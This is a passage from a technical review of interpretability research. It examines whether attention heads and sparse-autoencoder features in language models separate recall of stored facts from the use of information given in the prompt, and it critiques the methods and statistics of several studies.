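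Memory and prompt can be compared more directly when they conflict, because each supports a different answer to the same question. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, disabled groups of layers in GPT-2 XL while it answered questions about capitals after a false statement. Early feed-forward layers and later attention layers both mattered, whether the model gave the true capital or the one in the prompt. At the level of whole layers, both answers seem to depend on much the same sequence of steps.

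### Memory heads and context heads

Some attention heads might still handle stored facts while others handle facts given in the prompt. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for such heads using prompts that state a country's capital and then ask for it in a question-and-answer format. For example, a prompt might state that London is Poland's capital, so that *Warsaw* is the stored answer and *London* is the prompt's answer. They paired 248 countries with one another's capitals, which gave about 63,000 prompts.

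Each head adds a vector $o_h$ to the residual stream at the last position. If $w_y$ is the direction that raises the logit of word $y$, the head's score is

$$s_h = o_h^{\top}\big(w_{\text{Warsaw}} - w_{\text{London}}\big) .$$

Yu and colleagues call heads with consistently positive scores *memory heads* and those with consistently negative scores *in-context heads*. Later papers say *context heads*.

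Yu and colleagues multiplied the output of one memory head, out of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b, by −0.7. The share of prompts on which the model gave the prompt's answer rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share with the stored answer fell from 43% to 4%. This is a large effect for one head, but the negative factor reverses the head's output so that it counts against the stored answer, whereas a factor of zero would only remove it. Strengthening the same head had a much smaller effect, raising the share of stored answers only from 43% to 50%.

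The head also has too broad a name, and may be better described as a head for facts about places. Its weights mainly promote geographical words. When Yu and colleagues applied the same intervention to CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many domains, both stored answers and prompt answers became less common.

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a similar head in GPT-2 Small. Its weights map a country's initial vector to capital cities, so part of the stored fact is in the head itself. On the same prompts, a second head helps carry the country's name to the last position, but its weights contain no such mapping, and it is also active in tasks that depend only on the prompt. One model can evidently have a head specialized in a type of fact and another that is used for both stored facts and information in the prompt.

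### What happens when researchers prune them?

Jin and colleagues measured each head's effect by intervening on it. Their method, *path patching*, has three steps.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record every head's output.
2. Run it on a version in which a placeholder replaces the false capital, and record the outputs again.
3. Repeat the original run with every head fixed at its output from the first step, except head $h$, which gets its output from the second.

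If $a_c$ is the prompt's answer and $a_m$ the stored one, the head's context score is

$$S_c(h) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(P(a_c) - P(a_m)\big)_{\text{step 1}} - \big(P(a_c) - P(a_m)\big)_{\text{step 3}}\Big] .$$

Suppose *London* and *Warsaw* have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 in the original run, and 0.4 and 0.5 after the swap. The score is $0.3 - (-0.1) = 0.4$, so the head supports *London*. A similar procedure gives each head a memory score.

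Jin and colleagues made models rely more on the prompt by setting the attention heads with the lowest context scores to zero, and more on memory by setting those with the lowest memory scores to zero. Averaged over eight models, the first intervention raised the use of prompt answers from 50.3% to 88.8%, and the second raised the use of stored answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. They selected the heads using only questions about capitals. Pruning the same heads also worked for questions about official languages, countries and continents, but the size of the effect varied. In GPT-2 XL, pruning raised the use of stored answers from 59.2% to 97.9% for capitals, but only from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents.

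Jin and colleagues suggest that memory heads and context heads may be "mutually exclusive". Their results look like a double dissociation, but there are two reasons for doubt.

Heads appear to serve only one source partly because they are scored by the difference between their effects on the two answers. A head that raises the logits of *Warsaw* and *London* by 2 each scores zero and gets neither label, even if the model needs it for both answers, while a head that raises only *Warsaw*, by 0.5, counts as a memory head. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which studies conflicts between two stored facts, some heads contributed strongly to both competing answers, and the researchers had to filter them out to find heads that supported only one.

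The two answers also compete. When a model stops giving *London*, it will often give *Warsaw* instead, so a rise in stored answers doesn't establish that memory is undamaged. A better test is to prune the context heads and then ask for the capital with no false statement in the prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) reports this comparison for facts from six domains. In Gemma-2b, pruning with Jin and colleagues' method to favour memory reduced accuracy on these plain questions from 78.1% to 61.2%. On questions about who wrote a book, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 33.3%. Some of the pruned heads must therefore have been helping with recall. The split was cleaner in LLaMA-2 7B, where accuracy fell only from 82.5% to 80.6%, and in LLaMA-3 8B, where it rose slightly.

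### Heads that change sides

Li and colleagues' main argument is that a head's role changes with the prompt. They compared three kinds of prompt.

- *Clean:* "The name of the capital city of France is".
- *Substitution:* one false sentence, which says that the capital is Beijing, comes first.
- *Coherent:* a passage presents Beijing as the capital and describes its importance to France, then asks the question.

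Gemma-2b gave the true answer less often with the passage than with the single sentence. Across the six domains, it answered truthfully on 78.1% of clean prompts, 11.3% of substitution prompts and 0.2% of coherent prompts.

The first experiment removed whole components from Gemma. Removing almost any component lowered the probability of the true answer on clean prompts but raised it on coherent prompts. Only one of the 26 feed-forward layers and six of the 26 attention layers had the same helpful effect on the true answer in all three kinds of prompt when removed.

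This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because it could happen even if every component kept the same function throughout. The true answer's probability starts near its maximum on clean prompts and near zero on coherent ones, so almost any damage to the model would lower it in the first case and raise it in the second.

The results for individual heads are more informative because they include both answers. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's false answer in substitution prompts about capitals.

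| Head removed | False answer, substitution | False answer, coherent | True answer, substitution | True answer, coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

Li and colleagues call all four "context heads" because removing them helps the model follow the context. By Jin and colleagues' definition they would be memory heads, since a head whose removal makes the false answer more likely was supporting the true one. Under either label, removing either of the last two heads favours the false answer after one false sentence but the true answer after a passage.

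A floor or ceiling effect could also explain part of this reversal. But removing the first two heads still raised the false answer on coherent prompts, so that answer had room to rise. A comparison with randomly chosen heads would show how unusual the reversal is, but the table includes only the top four heads.

The cause of the reversal is also unclear, because the coherent prompts differ from the substitution prompts in more than coherence. They are longer, repeat the false answer, and use a "Question: … Answer:" format, any of which could change where a head attends.

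Another problem is that removing more heads did not always help more. Li and colleagues selected heads whose individual removal most helped the true answer on coherent prompts, then removed several at once on different prompts. The true answer's probability was 0.03 with no heads removed, 0.12 with one, 0.24 with three and 0.14 with ten. The effect of removing a head therefore seems to depend on which earlier heads are still working, because if each head independently supported one source, removing more of them should have kept helping.

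### How one head can do both jobs

The same attention head contributes to recalling stored facts and to using information from the prompt, and its input determines which contribution is larger. Li and colleagues call this the *superposition of contextual information and parametric memory* and illustrate it with a two-layer transformer that has one attention head per layer and no feed-forward layers.

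The model learns two tasks that end in the same token, $q$. In the recall task, a subject $s$ appears somewhere in the text, and the model must give the answer paired with $s$ in training. In the induction task, the model must repeat the token $b$ that followed an earlier $q$. The first head marks each token with the one before it. The second head does the rest, and four numbers describe its strengths:

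- $C_1$ is its attention score for a token marked as following $q$, and $C_3$ is how strongly it copies that token.
- $C_2$ is its attention score for a subject, and $C_4$ is how strongly it produces the subject's stored answer.

A text that contains both a subject and an earlier $q$ puts the tasks in conflict. Attention weights depend on the exponentials of the scores, so the model gives the stored answer if

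$$e^{C_2} C_4 > e^{C_1} C_3$$

and otherwise copies $b$. For example, let $C_1 = 2$, $C_2 = 1$ and $C_3 = C_4 = 1$. The two sides are 2.7 and 7.4, so the model copies. If more training on the fact raised $C_4$ to 3, the left side would be 8.2 and the model would recall.

This model also shows why removing two heads can be worse than removing one. When the model copies its answer from the prompt instead of recalling it, both heads look like context heads. Removing the first head removes the mark on $b$, so the second head can no longer find it and instead attends to the subject and produces the stored answer. Removing both heads would also remove this recall of the fact.

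In a simplified setting, Li and colleagues proved that ordinary training can produce a second head of this kind. However, the head in their toy model has to do both jobs, because its layer has no other head and the model has no feed-forward layer to hold the facts. Chen and colleagues likewise found both kinds of information in the attention weights only after they left out the feed-forward layers. A large model has hundreds of heads and could use different ones for the two jobs. The proof therefore shows that shared heads can arise, while the evidence that they do comes from Gemma.

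### Testing more models and more wordings

Most studies of memory heads tested older models on one type of question. In September 2026, *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller) repeated Yu and colleagues' behavioural experiments on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, using 47,299 prompts about capitals and five other types of fact.

As in the original study, larger models tended to give more stored answers (rank correlation 0.53). The original study also found that models resist false claims about frequently mentioned countries more strongly, but this held in only 17 of the 31 models and was absent in the largest, Qwen3-32B.

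The prompt's wording often mattered more than either. With the same false statement in the prompt, Qwen3-14B never gave the stored capital in Yu and colleagues' question format, but gave it on 95% of prompts when the question became "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

The text between the false statement and the question also affected the answers. Coherent passages supporting the false claim increased prompt answers in all 31 models. But in Pythia-2.8B, 128 tokens about plant cells also raised prompt answers, from 29% to 93%. The same filler could have the opposite effect in other model families, and it lowered prompt answers by 38.8 percentage points in the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 base model. This makes it harder to conclude that coherence caused the reversals in the heads Li and colleagues studied.

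Fouilhé and colleagues converted each layer's vector into word scores and found that the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Their results also show that a model's preference on one template is a poor predictor of its preference on another, so when researchers label heads using a single template, the labels may reflect the template's wording rather than the heads' roles. The study didn't intervene on heads, and it doesn't prove that heads switch roles, since heads with fixed roles could contribute different amounts under different wordings.

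### When attention suppresses a stored fact

Another September 2026 paper, *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick), examines how attention and feed-forward layers affect each other when a prompt contradicts a stored fact. The researchers tested seven models that accept both text and images. Each prompt contained a false written statement about a celebrity, building or artwork, followed by a question that identified the same subject either by name or with a picture. They kept only cases in which the model recognized the subject and knew the true fact.

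The table gives the percentage of stored answers for some of the largest gaps, together with one reversal.

| Model | Question | Subject named | Subject pictured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Country of a building | 2.2 | 83.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B | Artist | 25.9 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Artist | 4.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Country of a building | 35.2 | 55.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Artist | 13.1 | 6.7 |

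To find the cause, Paraselli and colleagues tested the first three models on types of question with large gaps. They removed feed-forward layers at the subject's tokens, five at a time. This reduced the preference for the stored answer much more for pictures than for names. So the feed-forward layers supplied the stored fact for pictures but contributed little for names.

One possible reason is that feed-forward layers always contribute less for names. Another is that attention to the false statement suppresses their contribution. To test this, Paraselli and colleagues blocked the subject's tokens from attending to the false statement. The preference for the stored answer rose sharply for names but only slightly for pictures. They then repeated the test while holding the feed-forward outputs at their values from an ordinary run, and most of the rise for names disappeared. Attention to the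 false statement therefore affected the answer largely through the feed-forward layers, which supports the second explanation.

They propose that a model takes more layers to work out who or what a picture shows, and that the feed-forward layers have added the stored fact by then. In a further test, they inserted the picture's vectors from later layers into the first layer, which gave the model an early representation of the subject. The model then gave the stored answer less often, at a rate closer to the rate for names.

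These experiments support the link between feed-forward layers and stored facts, but they are evidence against treating attention as a separate system for handling the prompt. Ablating attention at the subject's name would change how much the feed-forward layers contribute from memory, so ablations may not cleanly separate the two kinds of layer even if they have different jobs.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) gives stronger evidence for specialized heads, from cases where an image conflicts with stored knowledge. Removing a small group of heads disrupted 68–96% of answers based on stored knowledge but only 0.8–7.5% of answers based on the image. The study classified 2.5–4.8% of heads as important to the choice. This is strong evidence for one half of a double dissociation. However, copying the outputs of these heads between runs could restore either kind of answer, so they may help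 the model choose a source rather than store the facts.

### Which kind of separation survives?

The evidence best supports a statistical tendency for different components to handle stored facts and mappings given in the prompt. Feed-forward layers contribute heavily to stored associations, and models need attention to find pairings in the prompt. A minority of heads also have fairly consistent effects. Li and colleagues' own steering method depends on selecting heads that help in all three kinds of prompt, and the heads they chose using prompts about capitals also worked for prompts about sports and companies.

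The claim that heads in general have fixed roles is much harder to defend. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, excluding attention to "sink" tokens, which heads attend to when they have nothing useful to read. In the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that heads range from those whose attention depends only on the types of token present to induction heads, whose attention depends on patterns in the particular text. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticizes giving heads discrete names based on the tasks in which researchers find them, since one head can have several functions.

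A head's role can change between prompts even though its weights don't. The weights determine what the head writes when it reads a given vector, but the prompt affects where it attends. A head that turns countries into capitals will support *Warsaw* while it attends to "Poland". If a long passage draws its attention to other words, it may stop supporting *Warsaw* or even favour a different answer.

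A head that always copies could also be labeled "memory" on one prompt and "context" on another, because these labels describe which answer the head supports, not whether it copies that answer or looks it up. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL both a true and a false statement about a capital. The model chose the true answer 97.6% of the time, but it now copied that answer from the prompt instead of extracting it from the country's name. A copying head in that run would support the stored answer and could be mistaken for a memory head.

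## Do sparse autoencoders assign the two to different features?

Attention heads and layers only loosely separate recalling stored facts from using mappings given in the prompt. Features could separate them more cleanly, since a single head can write many features. Hoang and colleagues looked for such a separation in Gemma-2-2B by selecting a set of SAE features for each of five tasks. The sets for four prompt-dependent tasks shared no features with the set for the fifth, recalling a city's country. This is the most direct evidence that the two abilities rely on different features, but the selection method may account for much of the separation.

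### The two selection rules

Hoang and colleagues used three SAEs from the SAEBench collection: a ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE and a Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE. The last fixes the average number of active features per token across a batch, instead of the number for each token. Each SAE has 65,536 features and reads the residual stream after layer 12 of the model's 26.

Four of the five tasks put examples or rules in the prompt.

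- *Copying:* a pattern of random words appears twice, and the model must give the word that followed it the first time.
- *Word content:* the prompt gives labels to pairs of trigger words, such as *find* for "produce" and "smell" or *our* for "names" and "drop". The model must spot the triggers among distracting words and give their label.
- *Rule completion:* the storpist prompt.
- *Translation:* the list of English and German words that ends with "apple".

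Each of these tasks has 50,000 examples in 1,000 groups of 50 and includes only examples that Gemma answers correctly. The examples in a group share a context, such as one set of rules, but end in different queries.

To enter a task's set, a feature had to be active at the prompt's last token in at least 45,000 of the 50,000 examples. It also had to be active in at least 45 of the 50 examples in at least 900 of the groups. This rule excludes features tied to one word or one group of prompts. Hoang and colleagues call the features that pass it candidates for a pointer-like role.

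The fifth task, recalling a city's country, provides the value-like candidate features. The researchers trained a RAVEL mask to select which activations to copy from one city to another so that the country changes but the other attributes don't. They included every feature with a positive mask value at the end of training.

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 5 | 4 |
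| Word content | 25 | 9 | 14 |
| Rule completion | 78 | 22 | 20 |
| Translation | 27 | 14 | 16 |
| City's country | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |

The ReLU city set contains a fifth of the dictionary, which seems too many if only a few features represent France, Japan and other countries. Hoang and colleagues say the mask finds the smallest set of features needed for the swap. However, Karvonen and colleagues, who built the version of the mask used there, say only that training optimizes for changing the target attribute and preserving the others. They mention no penalty for selecting too many features, so the city sets may include many that contribute little.

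### Features that several in-context tasks share

Hoang and colleagues compared sets by dividing the number of features in both by the number in either:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} .$$

In the TopK SAE, copying and word content scored 0.40, which works out to four shared features out of the five for copying. In the Matryoshka SAE, word content scored 0.36 with translation and 0.31 with rule completion, or eight shared features in each case. The highest score in the ReLU SAE was 0.13, between word content and rule completion.

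Hoang and colleagues conclude that ReLU features recur less across tasks, but part of the gap comes from how overlap is measured. Sets of 25 and 78 features can't score above 0.32, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one. A score of 0.13 corresponds to 12 shared features, about half of the 25-feature word-content set, while two random sets of those sizes would share 0.03 features on average. So the recurrence is well above chance in all three SAEs.

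The function of the recurring features is less clear. They might support an operation that several tasks need, such as finding an earlier match. But the selection rule would also include features that are active on almost any text or that respond to the prompt's format. For example, the full rule-completion prompt ends with "A:" and the translation prompt with "German:", so a feature that responds to a colon before an answer could be selected for both.

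Very active features also tend to be hard to interpret. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features each. The ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and more than 30% in some SAEs. The features with the largest share of activation tended to be less interpretable and more redundant, meaning that several had nearly the same direction. Some of the pointer-like candidates may be features like these. Measuring the candidates' activation on ordinary text would show how many are active only when a prompt calls for copying or lookup.

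### Removing the in-context sets

Because a feature can be active on every prompt without affecting the answer, Hoang and colleagues removed each in-context set at the last token and measured accuracy on the same task. For comparison, they removed 20 other sets of equal size whose features had similar activation frequency and strength. The table shows percent accuracy after each removal, with the average over the 20 comparison sets in brackets. Accuracy without any removal would be 100 percent, because the test used only examples that the model gets right.

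| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7 (98.3) | 65.1 (95.7) | 64.3 (95.8) |
| Word content | 76.5 (93.4) | 18.4 (93.6) | 19.9 (94.7) |
| Rule completion | 71.3 (94.4) | 47.1 (95.7) | 17.9 (92.1) |
| Translation | 89.9 (98.7) | 72.9 (98.2) | 66.0 (97.5) |

Removing the selected set reduced performance more than removing the comparison sets in all 12 cases, by at least four standard deviations of the comparison results. The effects are large in the TopK and Matryoshka SAEs. Removing nine of the 65,536 TopK features eliminated most of the model's ability to do the word-content task. The ReLU copying result is much weaker, since removing the five selected features reduced performance by only 2.6 percentage points more than removing five others.

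The comparison features were probably a little less consistent than the selected ones, because the selection rule keeps every feature that passes its thresholds, so each comparison feature must have failed at least one. This difference could matter for the 2.6-point gap but is unlikely to explain the 75-point gap.

The word-content results also suggest that the features do more than look up the right label. Hoang and colleagues' example prompt defines two labels, so a model that could no longer match labels to triggers, but still answered with one of the two, should be right about half the time. Removing the features lowered accuracy to 18.4%, so the model must often have either systematically given the wrong label or given a word that was not a label. If it was the latter, the removal resembles Yang and colleagues' ablation of task-recognition heads, after which the model no longer kept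 to the allowed answers.

### Would the sets fail to overlap by chance?

None of the 12 in-context sets shares a feature with the city set from the same SAE. To judge how surprising this is, suppose that the city set were a random draw from the dictionary. With $N$ features in the dictionary, $K$ in the city set and $k$ in the in-context set, the expected number of shared features and the probability of sharing none are

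$$\mathbb{E} = \frac{kK}{N}, \qquad P(0) = \binom{N-K}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k} \approx \left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right)^{k} .$$

For rule completion, the expected number of shared features is about 15 in the ReLU SAE ($78 \times 12{,}900 / 65{,}536$) and about one in the TopK SAE ($22 \times 2{,}828 / 65{,}536$). The next table shows the expected number for each set, with the probability of no overlap in brackets.

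| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1.0 (33%) | 0.2 (80%) | 0.2 (79%) |
| Word content | 4.9 (0.4%) | 0.4 (67%) | 0.8 (45%) |
| Rule completion | 15.4 (0.000004%) | 0.9 (38%) | 1.1 (32%) |
| Translation | 5.3 (0.3%) | 0.6 (54%) | 0.9 (40%) |

The lack of overlap is striking in the ReLU SAE, but it is weak evidence for separate features in the TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, whose in-context features have the clearest effects on accuracy. Pooling the four tasks doesn't change this much. When features that recur across tasks are counted only once, chance alone would still produce no overlap at least 13% of the time in the TopK SAE and at least 11% in the Matryoshka SAE.

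The calculation assumes that a feature is equally likely to be in the city set whether or not it is in an in-context set. Real dictionaries don't satisfy this assumption. For example, some features may never be active, and those can't enter an in-context set. If half of the TopK dictionary were inactive and the city set contained only active features, the expected overlap for rule completion would double to 1.9 features, and the probability of no overlap would fall to 14%.

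In the ReLU SAE, the two sets of features clearly aren't independent, since they overlap far less than random sets would. The model may use different features for stored facts and for mappings in the prompt, or the two selection rules may tend to pick out different features regardless of what the model does.

### How the rules push the sets apart

The in-context rule requires a feature to be active on at least 90% of prompts, however much their words and answers differ. A feature for France would fail even on the city prompts, because most cities aren't in France.

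The mask rewards variation. Suppose that feature $j$ has activation $a_j$ at "Paris" and $b_j$ at "Tokyo". With $s = \sigma(m_j/T)$, the swap gives it the activation $(1-s)\,a_j + s\,b_j$, and a small change in the mask value $m_j$ changes this by

$$\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial m_j} = \frac{s(1-s)}{T}\,(b_j - a_j) .$$

If the feature is equally active at both cities, the bracket is zero and training does not push the mask to select it. For example, a feature with an activation of 5 at every city gets no training signal, while one that goes from 0 at "Paris" to 4 at "Tokyo" gets a strong one. The mask therefore tends to miss features that are always active to the same degree.

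Hoang and colleagues' counts show how different the resulting populations are. When they studied the effects of individual features, they required at least eight usable contexts for each. The share of city features with fewer than eight was 40% in the ReLU SAE, 59% in the TopK SAE and 52% in the Matryoshka SAE. A feature with so few contexts is unlikely to meet any rule that requires activity on nine out of ten prompts.

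These biases make overlap unlikely but not impossible, because both rules could select a feature that is active on every prompt but varies in strength from city to city. With 12,900 features in the ReLU city set, one might have expected a few such features.

The two rules also apply to different tokens. The in-context rule applies to the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. According to the appendix to Karvonen and colleagues' paper, the RAVEL swap takes place at the last token of the city's name, several tokens before the answer.

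This difference alone could produce separate sets of features. The model collects information about the city at "Paris", and at the final "of" it combines the requested relation with what attention extracts. Kharlapenko and colleagues' features for detecting a task and those for executing it are also active on different tokens, although both serve the same task. If Hoang and colleagues had read the features at the final "of" in each city prompt, they might have found some of the features that are active at the end of the storpist prompt.

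A fair comparison would apply both rules to both kinds of task at matching positions, giving four sets. Researchers could collect the features that are active at the end of at least 90% of city prompts, and train a mask on storpist prompts to find the activations that, when swapped, change *stopin* into another invented word. The separation would come mainly from the method if sets from the same rule overlapped most, and from the model if the greatest overlap was between sets from the same task.

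### Source, role and the missing ablations

Even with identical rules, these tasks couldn't show whether features divide by the source of the answer or by their role, because they only compare stored contents with operations given in the prompt, which differ in both source and role. They leave out operations on stored facts, such as "say a capital", and contents that the prompt supplies, such as "say Sally".

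Translation comes closest to separating source from role, since the model has to get *Apfel* from its weights. Half of the 16 translation features in the Matryoshka SAE also belong to the word-content set, where the answer is in the prompt, and none belongs to the city-recall set. If features divided by source, we would expect at least some translation features to resemble those for city recall. The overlap hints that role matters more than source, but translation and word content share a selection rule and a token position, which could also explain it.

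Removing the 16 translation features also cut translation accuracy to 66.0%. Features that pass the pointer-like rule can therefore affect an answer that comes from the weights, so such features do not serve only mappings given in the prompt. This result is consistent with Hoang and colleagues' treatment of translation as a mixed case.

Hoang and colleagues removed each in-context set of features only while the model did the task that the set came from, so the ablations don't show a double dissociation. They don't report testing whether removing the rule-completion features changes the model's answer to "The city of Paris is located in the country of", or whether removing the city features changes its answer to the storpist prompt. Without the first test, the ablations don't show even a single dissociation, because the model might need the 20 rule-completion features in the Matryoshka SAE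 to produce an answer of any kind.

The first test would take little work, since it needs only a few dozen features and the existing prompts. The second is harder to interpret because removing 12,900 features, a fifth of the dictionary, could disrupt almost any task. It would need comparison sets of the same size and at the same token.

Hoang and colleagues say that their result applies to the selected sets of features and doesn't imply that the whole dictionary divides into value-like and pointer-like regions. In the TopK SAE, the five sets together cover only about 4% of the dictionary. The study also covers only one model, one layer and one dictionary size.

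### Separate features can share directions

Counting shared features treats any two features as completely different, even if their directions are close. In the toy SAE with $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, the sets {1} and {2} have no overlap. But the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so projecting out $d_1$ also removes part of what feature 2 contributes.

The problem is larger in Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, fewer than the number of features in any city set. Unless the city features' directions lie in a smaller subspace, they can be combined to produce any vector in the stream, including the direction of every pointer-like feature. The two groups could therefore have no features in common and still overlap completely as subspaces. A more informative comparison would measure how close each in-context feature is to its nearest city feature, and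 whether random features of similar frequency are further away.

SAE training can also separate features that the model doesn't. Karvonen and colleagues describe *feature absorption*, which happens when one concept implies another. Every pig is a mammal, so instead of activating both "pig" and "mammal" for a pig, an SAE may activate only "pig" and learn a second feature for mammals other than pigs. If copying features behaved the same way, a general copying feature would be inactive wherever a specific one, such as "'board' is next", activated in its place. The general feature could then miss the 90% threshold even though the model uses the same mechanism throughout. Absorption became worse in larger dictionaries for most SAE types, but only slightly worse for Matryoshka SAEs.

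### Do SAEs find the model's own features?

The comparison tells us about the model only if the SAE's features correspond to something the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data for which the true features are known. They made vectors of 100 numbers by adding together about 20 out of 3,200 random directions, then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 features each. For each true direction $f_i$, they found the closest feature in the SAE:

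$$\text{recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \frac{f_i^{\top} d_j}{\lVert f_i \rVert\,\lVert d_j \rVert} .$$

When all true features were equally frequent, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAE types, including Matryoshka, recovered almost none, although they explained about two-thirds of the variance in the data. For one of these types, only three of the 3,200 true features had a match above 0.8. When frequencies varied widely, as they do in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

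This evidence suggests that the TopK results are more trustworthy than the Matryoshka ones, but a lack of overlap is unsurprising in some SAEs, including the TopK SAE. The bias toward frequent features may also affect the two groups differently. Features for one country are probably rare in training text, so an SAE may represent them less faithfully than features that help with many kinds of prompt.

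Korznikov and colleagues used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the same layer that Hoang and colleagues studied, to train the partly random SAEs that did as well as fully trained ones on RAVEL. The partly random SAEs also scored close to the fully trained ones on how well a language model could describe their features (0.87 against 0.90) and how well a few features could identify a known concept (0.69 against 0.72). Selecting features on a partly random SAE would therefore be a useful control for the lack of overlap. If it also produced small in-context sets, a large city set and no overlap, the result would depend little on what the SAE had learned.

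There is a case for the defence. One of the three kinds of partly random SAE isn't as random as it sounds, because it lets each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to the random starting direction $r$ stays at or above 0.8. Such a direction can take the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u ,$$

where $u$ is any learned direction at right angles to $r$. Its similarity to $u$ is 0.6, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. These SAEs had considerable room to learn, so their good scores don't prove that learned directions are unimportant. The other two kinds, which freeze the encoder or the decoder completely, are harder to explain away.

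The scores may also be too crude to detect real differences. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each, and only seven of 34 scores could reliably distinguish the variants. RAVEL's overall score was one of the seven, but a different variant had the best RAVEL cause score for each seed. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't certify meaningful features, which is a weaker claim than saying that SAEs don't learn any.

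The random baselines don't undermine the ablation results either. When Hoang and colleagues removed nine features, accuracy fell to 18.4%, and removing similar features didn't have that effect. Those nine directions therefore matter for the task, even if none of them corresponds to a human concept.

### Would another training run give the same sets?

An SAE's training starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to a different dictionary of features. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, report an earlier finding by Paulo and Belrose that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features. TopK SAEs depended more on the starting weights than ReLU SAEs did.

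Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on a small model, Pythia-70m, from three random starts. They called a feature stable if each of the other two SAEs had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. After a billion tokens of training, 64% of features were stable when the SAE kept 64 features active per token, and 56% when it kept 128. With 256 active features, only 3% were stable, partly because most features in the dictionary were rarely or never active.

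The matches seem genuine. At the two sparser settings, matched features were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation near zero. It is also possible to predict fairly well from a single SAE which of its features will reappear. Features with close neighbours in the dictionary were more stable than isolated ones. How often a feature was active was only a weak predictor of its stability, so we can't assume that the in-context features are stable just because they are active on most prompts.

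The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens. By a strict standard, 2% of features matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction came close to its final quality much earlier. RAVEL scores went up and down without a clear trend, so an SAE can do well at swapping countries even when its individual features would still change a lot with more data.

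The 29% figure isn't an estimate of how many of Hoang and colleagues' features would reappear, because their SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens. But they used only one SAE of each type and didn't match features between types, so we can't tell from their results whether the five copying features in the ReLU SAE represent the same things as the five in the TopK SAE.

Defenders of SAEs can reasonably reply to the instability that different features may span the same subspace. Suppose the model uses a two-dimensional plane for some job. One SAE might cover it with the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and another with $(0.7, 0.7)$ and $(-0.7, 0.7)$. No feature in one has a close match in the other, but both describe the same plane. Ghosh and colleagues cite supporting work by Gerasimov and others, which found that features that changed from run to run contributed little to reconstruction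 and clustered in small subspaces that did reappear. The performance of whole dictionaries is also consistent. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, RAVEL scores had a standard deviation of only 0.009 across five training runs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

If this reply is right, the subspace is the more dependable unit, and a list of individual features is partly arbitrary. SAEs can then still describe what a layer contains, but a comparison that counts shared features may still be unreliable, because the count could change with the random initialization even if the subspaces stayed the same. Repeating the selection on several SAEs trained from different initializations would show how much the count changes.

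### Using the model's own neurons

Researchers could avoid depending on a trained dictionary by studying the neurons in the model's feed-forward layers, which are the same in every analysis of a given model. (The "neurons" in the RAVEL comparisons were entries of the residual-stream vector.) Each feed-forward neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Most researchers had turned to SAEs because a single neuron is often active on unrelated inputs.

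Two papers from 2026 give reasons to doubt that judgment. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argued in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are also predictable and easy to describe briefly.

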